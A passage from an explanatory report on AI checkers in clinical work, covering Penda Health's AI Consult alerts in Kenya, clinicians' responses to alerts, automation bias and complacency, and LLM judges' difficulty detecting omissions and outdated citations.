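Even under the human-based highlights, translators left most of the text unchanged. The Italian translators changed 37% of it, and the Dutch translators changed 26%. These percentages count characters, so correcting only the ending of a highlighted word counts as a small change. The translators therefore responded to a larger share of the highlights than these percentages.

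Sarti and colleagues tested whether the highlights themselves prompted the edits by checking how often translators without highlights changed the same passages. Italian translators without highlights changed 18% of them, half the rate of those who saw the highlights. Dutch translators without highlights changed 28%, slightly more than those who saw them. The same design therefore prompted extra edits among the Italians but apparently none among the Dutch. With only three translators per condition in each language, this may reflect a few individuals as much as any difference between the two countries.

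The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed statement or a wrong number. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than those without. Yet most translators said afterwards that the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster.

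The questionnaire results were a reason to drop the highlights, but the result for planted errors was a reason to keep them. The result for planted errors deserves more weight because people can't easily know which errors they would have missed without the highlights. But it is based on few cases, and the benefit may not last if the flags irritate professionals every day.

Some translators noticed that the highlights had missed errors, so they disregarded the highlights and checked every sentence. In Meyer's terms, they had given up reliance. This was a sensible response to an incomplete checker, but it meant that the highlights saved them no work.

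### Is the user at fault?

Some of the people who approve alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital did not trust clinicians to do the right thing without one. On that view, an ignored flag is a lapse to be fixed with more training or an alert that is harder to ignore. Clinicians tend to reply that the flags are poor and that they could not finish their work without ignoring them.

The allergy and Mayo Clinic figures mostly support clinicians' decisions to dismiss alerts. It is reasonable for a doctor to quickly close a pop-up that appears before anyone can act on it, or that repeatedly warns about a drug the patient already takes.

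Overrides of the kidney alerts are harder to excuse, since about 70% of those sampled were unjustified. But the prescribers who overrode alerts less often were only slightly better at choosing which ones to override. If carelessness in a few individuals were the main cause, that difference should have been larger. When many doctors make the same mistake, it suggests that the alert's explanation of the risk was poor or that the doctors shared a gap in their knowledge, and a hospital can address either problem.

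Ignoring flags can also be reasonable for the doctor even when it is bad for patients. If reading an allergy alert takes ten seconds, the Alabama prescribers would have needed about 280 hours to read all of theirs, or roughly 16 minutes for each alert they accepted. A hospital would gladly pay for 16 minutes of a doctor's time to prevent a fatal reaction. The individual doctor has less reason to read the next alert, because it looks like all the others and she and her colleagues accept only about one in 95.

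The people responsible for an alert can measure how often it is right by running it silently and checking its flags against patients' charts. A doctor can't do this while treating a patient, so the people responsible should have to show that the flags are usually worth reading before they blame anyone for not reading them. If doctors still reject many flags that an audit has found to be correct, as they did with the kidney alerts, the hospital has a reason to explain the risk better, ask a pharmacist to step in or consider a block.

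## Tests of a three-level AI checker in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI checker called AI Consult to look for errors in consultation notes. Most of the people who write the notes are clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. When clinicians ignored good advice from the checker, Penda redesigned the alerts and coached its staff, but never blocked anything. Researchers have since tested AI Consult in a study of nearly 40,000 visits and in a randomised trial, so the evidence on it is better than on most AI checkers in daily use.

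### The first version: advice on request

From February 2024, clinicians could click a button in the electronic record to get a language model's comments on a visit. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated. But they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, which Obong’o and colleagues attribute partly to overconfidence. A clinician who is wrongly sure of a diagnosis has no reason to ask for advice, so a checker that runs only on request will miss some of the errors it is most needed for. Clinicians also complained about the tool's poor local knowledge. It sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya, and it could mistake a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

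Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed form of advice (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the model.

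The panel also found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of these (58%). Agweyu and colleagues report a rate of 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. The comparison may not be fair. When they re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could follow such advice just by leaving their notes alone, but they had to change their notes to follow helpful advice. If clinicians mostly changed nothing, that alone could explain much of the gap.

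### How the colours work

The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically, without a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When a clinician fills in an important field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

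| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | No flag |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore | Informational alert |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge | Required acknowledgement |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave everything as it is. If she changes something, the software runs the check again and may return a milder colour.

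Korom and colleagues describe red alerts as cases with a high probability or severity of harm. An alert about severe harm can still be wrong most of the time, so their inference that red alerts are likely to be right doesn't follow. Because the scale mixes severity with confidence, a clinician who sees a red alert can't tell which of the two caused it.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and it was awkward to take them back. Checking each field as the clinician left it solved this problem. But acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field, so the software checked whatever half-written note the clinician was working on and often produced another red pop-up. Engineers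 had to exclude acknowledgements from the events that start a check.

The original design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for problems that were worth raising but didn't justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was still coming. The tick shows that the check has finished, but clinicians could easily mistake it for approval.

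### Setting thresholds with examples

Penda adjusted AI Consult's thresholds by rewriting the prompt's definitions and examples of green, yellow and red responses. The tool has no numerical threshold that Penda could raise or lower.

Penda included examples to make sure missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were not unreasonable, but clinicians would have had to document histories very differently to satisfy all of them, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

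Penda based the second decision largely on what its clinicians could realistically do during a busy consultation, and little on whether the flags were correct. A missing temperature is quick to fix, while a fuller history takes time with every patient. Lowering the class of a correct flag makes sense if nobody will act on it, because it takes up clinicians' attention without preventing harm. But some gaps in the history do matter, and clinicians may now be alerted to them only by a yellow bell they don't have to open.

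Examples are also a rather imprecise way to set a threshold. Nobody can tell from the prompt how often a red alert will be right, and changing one example may have unintended effects on other alerts. Penda relied on testing with clinicians, who noticed immediately when the system produced too many alerts. Penda continued to adjust the prompt in the first month of use, for instance to stop requests for tests that its clinics couldn't perform.

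### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The first month was an induction period, and the main results come from the seven weeks after it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

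| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% and 29%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* praises the study but warns that unusually high initial error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results. The high initial rates certainly raise the absolute numbers, so a clinic whose staff make fewer errors should expect to prevent fewer of them, even if the percentage reduction is the same.

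The physicians often disagreed about what was an error. When two of them rated the same visit, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, lower than in the earlier example of two raters who picked mostly different severe errors. Random disagreement between raters who don't know which group a visit belongs to tends to hide a real difference between the groups, so it probably doesn't explain the benefit.

A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. A clinician who had always asked the right questions but now wrote down the answers would appear to make fewer errors, which could explain why history-taking improved most. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Rating by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors rather than 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned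 to write notes that score well with a language model.

The patients' own reports are inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance, and over 60% of patients gave no answer. Clinicians also spent longer on visits with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, which is a large increase for a busy clinic.

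OpenAI funded the study, employs several of its authors, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The blinded ratings and published analysis code offer some protection against bias, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result because it was evaluating its own product.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

Penda could run AI Consult in what it called shadow mode, which recorded the colours without showing them to the clinician. Brigham and Women's Hospital does much the same with new alerts. Penda used shadow mode throughout the study for the clinicians without access, so it knew which alerts they would have received.

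Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was red. Like an override rate, it doesn't show why clinicians left an alert unresolved. But it depends on the record at the end of the visit, so a clinician who closes the pop-up without reading it and fixes the problem later still leaves the visit in yellow or green.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. About 45% of visits in the AI group had a red result at the first check, so from that group's log alone, the alerts would have seemed to be having some effect. But the rates were similar among clinicians who saw no alerts, presumably because people add missing details as a visit goes on. Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were generally good, but the alerts had changed very little at that stage.

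Some of the causes were technical. When many clinicians used the system at once, responses took too long to be useful, and red alerts did not always appear. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Others came from how people worked. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so a warning about the prescription came too late.

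From March, Penda coached its clinicians to write notes during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also sent clinicians their left-in-red rates and their rank among peers, and many were surprised by how they compared.

The rate in the AI group then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in errors also grew. For treatment errors, it rose from 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 12.7% afterwards. The changes came close together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching may not get the same result.

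More than half of the final 20-point gap may have arisen before anybody saw an alert. By the end, about 35% of visits in the AI group were red at the first check, compared with 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, and the trend also appears for treatment alone. Clinicians may equally have learned which details a note needs to pass the check. The distinction matters little for vital signs, which clinicians need anyway, but a note can pass the check even if the diagnosis is wrong.

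Ranking clinicians by this measure could also encourage them to obey wrong alerts. By the end of the study, the clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have been excellent, but it also means they never ended a visit still disagreeing with a red alert. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest, in which case another ranking would probably not help.

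### Error rates by final colour

The physicians' ratings also give a rough test of the colours. This table shows how often they found an error in each part of a visit, depending on the colour of the last check. It includes visits in which the clinician never saw the colour.

| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
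| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, errors were clearly more common after red than after yellow, and after yellow than after green. For tests, the colour did not help predict errors. Yellow and green had almost the same error rate, and the rate for red is uncertain because few visits ended with a red result for tests. Penda therefore had little reason to interrupt clinicians over tests, at least until it had rewritten that part of the prompt.

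The physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits, so a red result for treatment raised the probability of an error only from about half to 68%. For diagnosis, they found no error in more than half of the visits left in red, so a left-in-red rate of zero is a poor target.

These figures do not exactly measure the precision of the alerts, because the error a physician found may not be the one the software flagged. Alerts that clinicians had acted on also dropped out of the red column, which changes the mix of visits that remain. Still, physicians judged that a third of the treatments with a green tick contained an error. An organisation that uses a similar tick should tell users that it means only that the check has finished and raised no concerns.

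### Harm after unheeded alerts

Penda's staff can report any case in which care may have harmed a patient or nearly did. They filed 12 such reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other group.

In three cases in the AI group, AI Consult gave a red or yellow alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One was the death of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the induction period, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements. The case is strong evidence that alerts have to reach the screen, but we can learn little from it about how clinicians respond to red alerts they have read.

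The checker failed in three more cases in the AI group. In one, a pregnant patient received a medicine that is unsafe in the first trimester, and AI Consult had not suggested anything safer. In the seventh case, there was too little information for any check to help.

Among the five reports in the other group, three involved red alerts that the software recorded in shadow mode but did not display. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The software had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. Following them might have prevented the lapse in care, though it is unknown whether the patient would have lived.

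Hiding the alerts made the comparison possible, and before the study nobody knew whether the alerts would help. Still, any organisation that runs a checker silently on live cases should decide beforehand whether someone will review the most serious alerts in time to act. Showing a few of them to a supervisor would weaken the comparison only slightly.

Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk, but there were only 12 reports, and staff may not notice when bad advice contributes to an error. The panel that reviewed AI Consult's first version considered 7.8% of the responses potentially harmful, although follow-up found no harm to those patients.

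### The randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, a trial began with patients' recovery as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 of them in the analysis. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

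Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, so the adjusted result suggests a benefit, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics recover less often for other reasons, the raw comparison can mislead. But the effect appears only after adjustment and might still be chance, so it isn't reliable. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement.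 Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

When an expert panel rated the notes, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. The University of Birmingham, where several of the authors work, emphasised the better ratings under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, so a reader could easily miss that the main outcome had not clearly changed.

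The panel also examined 1,000 red outputs. It rated 49.4% of them as definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% as mostly so, a total of 91.8%. It considered 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. It then judged whether each clinician's response had been justified, and the trial's flow diagram gives these counts:

| Clinician's response to the advice | Visits | Panel found it justified | Panel found it unjustified |
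|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |
| All | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

About two thirds of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had done some of what the software suggested, so the 71.6% does not mean that clinicians wrongly dismissed most of the alerts. The panel evidently thought these clinicians should have done more. Advice on a visit can contain several suggestions, and a clinician might order the test but not rewrite the history. The outright refusals are more worrying, because the panel judged 214 of them, or 92%, to be unjustified. In earlier research on drug-allergy alerts, by contrast, reviewers nearly always agreed with the doctors who rejected them.

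The panel may have been too strict. Its members had time to study the case, weren't facing the patient, and couldn't know about a question that the clinician had asked but not written down. A suggestion can also be "safe and appropriate" without being "necessary", so a clinician can sometimes leave it out without harming anyone. But even if half of the panel's objections were wrong, more than a third of the responses would still have been poor.

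Because the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool, it gives a better idea of ordinary use than the 2025 study, in which the benefit grew after the coaching began. The difference between the groups may also be smaller than the tool's real effect. All of Penda's clinicians could use the first version in 2024, and some in the control group had presumably used the second a few weeks earlier. If they had learned from it, the control group would have had some of the tool's benefit too. Visits with the tool were again longer, but only slightly, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

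This trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. Both studies used GPT-4o, an old model now, and a current one would probably give better advice. But clinicians might not follow that advice more closely, since the panel already accepted more than nine in ten of the red outputs.

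Both studies compared using the whole system with having no visible alerts. Neither included a block or compared red pop-ups with yellow bells for the same problem, so they can't show how much the required acknowledgement added. A block might have stopped some of the 214 unjustified refusals. But in the 2025 study, the first check was red in 35–50% of visits, and Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day. If every red alert had required a colleague's permission, the clinics would have had to find a colleague several hundred times a day, often for a diagnosis the physicians considered correct.

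## Complacency when people review AI output

In the first Kenyan study, physicians found an error in about a third of the treatments that AI Consult had marked with a green tick. Blocking every red alert would not have stopped these errors, because the software had not flagged them. Clinicians could still have caught the errors, but a green tick gives them little reason to check again. When an AI writes the document, the text can also contain unflagged errors.

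### Complacency, automation bias and alert fatigue

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two ways people rely too much on automated systems. The first, automation complacency, occurs when a person monitors a system less closely than she should and the results suffer. The second, automation bias, occurs when a person making a decision relies on the system's output instead of examining the evidence. She may then follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system did not point it out (an error of omission).

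Suppose an AI-drafted discharge letter contains a wrong dose. A doctor who signs it after a glance is complacent. If she instead opens the medication chart, sees a different dose and still keeps the AI's version, she has paid attention, so her mistake is automation bias without complacency.

Complacency and automation bias overlap in practice, and authors distinguish them differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey would also count a failure to notice an unflagged error as automation bias.

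Complacency affects how carefully people check unflagged text, so it is a different problem from alert fatigue, which affects how they respond to flags. A hospital that reduces alert fatigue by removing most of the false flags can make complacency worse. Doctors will probably read the remaining flags more carefully, but they will also have more reason to trust a letter without flags.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A doctor reviewing letters on a busy ward is therefore at greater risk of complacency than a volunteer with nothing else to do, and experiments without competing tasks may understate the problem.

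### Doctors who receive wrong output

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors and noticed missing information about as often as false statements.

That is a poor result for a safeguard. But a low catch rate alone doesn't prove complacency, because the physicians might have missed as many errors in a colleague's draft. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same errors in messages that the reviewers believe a person wrote.

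A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested AI advice instead of drafts. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

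Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, since the other half had none.

The control group also had AI advice, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have done unaided. Some of the 14 points may come from help the second group missed rather than harm from the wrong advice. The trial does show that a short course and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect these physicians from wrong advice.

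Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
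|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. This comparison again lacks an unaided baseline. Without any suggestion, inexperienced readers would presumably have rated fewer than 79.7% correctly, so their 60-point drop overstates the harm.

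*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below the baseline, so at least some of the harm in such experiments is real. The review also reports that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to show the source next to the claim on the screen.

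It is feasible to include a comparison group without AI help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family doctors in Madrid each saw 20 simulated patients and had AI help in randomly chosen consultations. A hospital could use this design for letters and plant errors in the AI's drafts.

### Recruiters with a better AI

If people pay less attention to a system they trust, a better AI could in principle lead to worse results. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presented a formal model in which higher AI quality reduces a person's incentive to make an effort. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave AI recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters.

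Big Think reports that the recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. The recruiters with the weaker AI were more critical and got better at working with it. In a summary quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins 2024), the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. The Pakistani trial and the mammogram study lack this comparison.

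The same reversal could happen with discharge letters. In this invented example, the better AI makes fewer errors, but doctors catch a smaller share of them:

| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 drafts | 50 | 30 |
| Share that doctors catch | 60% | 20% |
| Errors released | 20 | 24 |

The better AI would still be the right choice if doctors caught more than a third of its errors. If it made only 15 errors, fewer would remain than with the worse AI, even if nobody read its letters. Dell'Acqua's result is therefore a reason to measure the errors left after review, not to buy a bad system, because testing the AI alone can lead a hospital to choose the wrong product.

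### Omissions and the value of an absent flag

In the earlier discharge letter example, about 5% of all letters contained a serious error, but only 0.6% of unflagged letters did, because the checker found 90% of the errors. For types of error that a checker rarely finds, an unflagged letter is almost as likely to contain one as any other letter.

Omissions in clinical notes are one such type of error. Hospitals and practices use ambient scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a draft note. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in such notes. The usual automatic safeguard is an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the note with the transcript.

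To test these judges, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. They tried eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge also had to look for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

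When the judges scored both notes in a pair, they gave the lower score to the note with added or altered content in 79% to 94% of cases, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

In practice, a judge sees only one note. The best score-based design flagged 8.3% of incomplete notes and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference within what chance could produce. In the designs with a yes/no verdict, telling the judge to look for missing information raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from about 10% to 40%. It also raised the share of complete notes it flagged from about 8% to 32%, so most of the change came from flagging more notes whether or not anything was missing.

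Fox and colleagues suggest that when a note omits a fact, the model has no text to examine. They got better results when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version did this in several steps and another in a single prompt. Neither version worked reliably when a fact was missing from one section of the note but mentioned in another.

Suppose that 20% of notes lack an important fact. The next table calculates how many of the unflagged notes would still lack one:

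| Checker | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Unflagged notes that are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 19.7% |
| Fact list, several steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 14.4% |
| Checker in the discharge letter example | 90% | 10% | 2.7% |

When the ordinary judge doesn't flag a note, the risk that the note is incomplete falls only from 20% to 19.7%. Even with the best method, about one in seven unflagged notes is incomplete.

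A checker like this can do harm if it makes the doctor less careful. Suppose a doctor reviewing 50 incomplete notes would find the gap in 20 of them unaided. The single-prompt method flags about 18, and she corrects perhaps 15 of those. If she reads the other notes as carefully as before, she finds about 13 more gaps, for a total of 28. If she skims them and finds only three, the total is 18, two fewer than without the checker.

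Other models may do better than these judges, which ran on a single family of models without the step-by-step reasoning that many current systems use. When Fox and colleagues repeated two designs with a Gemini model, one design flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes and fewer than 4% of the complete ones. The lead author's company, Composo, uses an LLM judge in its own evaluations, but that judge was also close to chance on omissions, so the results don't favor the company.

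Clinicians' own notes are imperfect too. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts. Every note contained at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, because a good short note may leave things out on purpose. Still, a hospital that finds omissions in AI notes should check how many are in its doctors' own notes.

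The study also graded each missing fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models grading without written criteria agreed barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, although this test used a different pair of models and more facts. Two clinicians then graded 32 findings between them from a related audit of commercial scribes. The clinician who had no part in the study gave the same grade as the rubric in 9 of 12 cases, and the one who co-wrote the study did so in 16 of 20. The other seven grades were all one step away from the rubric's.

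That is encouraging for such a small sample. But on a three-grade scale, a difference of one grade can separate a critical omission from a supporting one, and a hospital might well block critical omissions and only warn about supporting ones.

### Outdated documents

A checker can also miss an error because its information is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether language models notice that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 replacements among internet technical standards, for which the publisher keeps an official index. Each model saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

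In some runs the model also received a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, all four models caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries, so that the record described 24 of the replaced documents as "in force". This is how many of those 24 the models caught:

| Model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record was incomplete |
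|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the model made no comment, so a user would have seen no sign of a problem. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't bring back the lost catches.

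The warning worked for three of the four models, but it brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues had included 48 older documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called none of them outdated with the record but eight with the warning, the same number as with no record. The models seem to have gone back to judging from the texts alone rather than weighing the record against them.

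A developer could run the two checks separately, using a simple lookup for the record and giving the model only the texts. If either check could raise a flag, GPT-5.5 and the damaged record would together have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations, compared with 33 when the model was given the record, but they would also have raised those eight false alarms. The test covers a single series of documents, and the results varied with the choice of deleted entries, so the ranking of the models isn't reliable. A hospital whose checker consults a list of current guidelines should still delete a few entries and see whether the checker detects the deletions.

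### When it makes sense to check less

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that people who miss a failure in a reliable system aren't necessarily complacent. Attention is limited, so even someone who divided it perfectly would check a reliable system only occasionally and miss some failures. Parasuraman and Manzey define complacency by comparing a person's monitoring with what it should have been, which allows for Moray's objection, but it is difficult to say how much monitoring a person should do.

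Suppose a close reading of a letter costs £10 of a doctor's time and finds 60% of the errors. By a rough calculation, the reading is worthwhile if the probability of an error × 60% × the harm in pounds is more than £10.

| Harm if the error is released | Read closely if more than this share of letters contain an error |
|---|---|
| £50 | 33% |
| £2,000 | 0.83% |
| £100,000 | 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000 |

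Among the unflagged discharge letters, 0.6% contained a serious error. If each error did £2,000 of harm, the doctor would be right to skim these letters, but only just. If some of the errors could kill a patient, she would be wrong to skim them. The objection therefore holds for many documents, but not for those with rare but very harmful errors. She can also compare every dose in a letter with the chart and skim the rest.

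This defence holds only if she knows how often the letters are wrong, and her experience is a poor guide to that. If she has found nothing wrong in 300 letters, the true error rate could still be about 1%, even if she would have noticed every error. If she notices only 30% of errors, the true rate could be above 3%. Both rates are above the threshold for £2,000 of harm.

Rare errors are harder to find, even for people who are trying. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. No automated system was involved, so some of what looks like complacency towards an accurate AI may be an effect of errors being rare. This is another reason to include an unaided group in experiments.

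### Remedies

The trial in Pakistan suggests that telling people to be careful isn't enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations also don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Forming a view first seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

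This order is easy to arrange when the AI only checks a letter, because the software can withhold its flags until the doctor has finished reading. If the AI wrote the letter, she can't read it before seeing the AI's work, but she could first list from the chart the diagnoses and medicines it has to contain, then open the draft and look for each one. A similar method helped language models find omissions, but Fox and colleagues didn't try it on people, so a hospital should test it before making it a rule.

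**Forced engagement.** Some interfaces make people think before they can accept the AI's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. One design made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A box labelled "I have checked this letter" would do much less to make people think.

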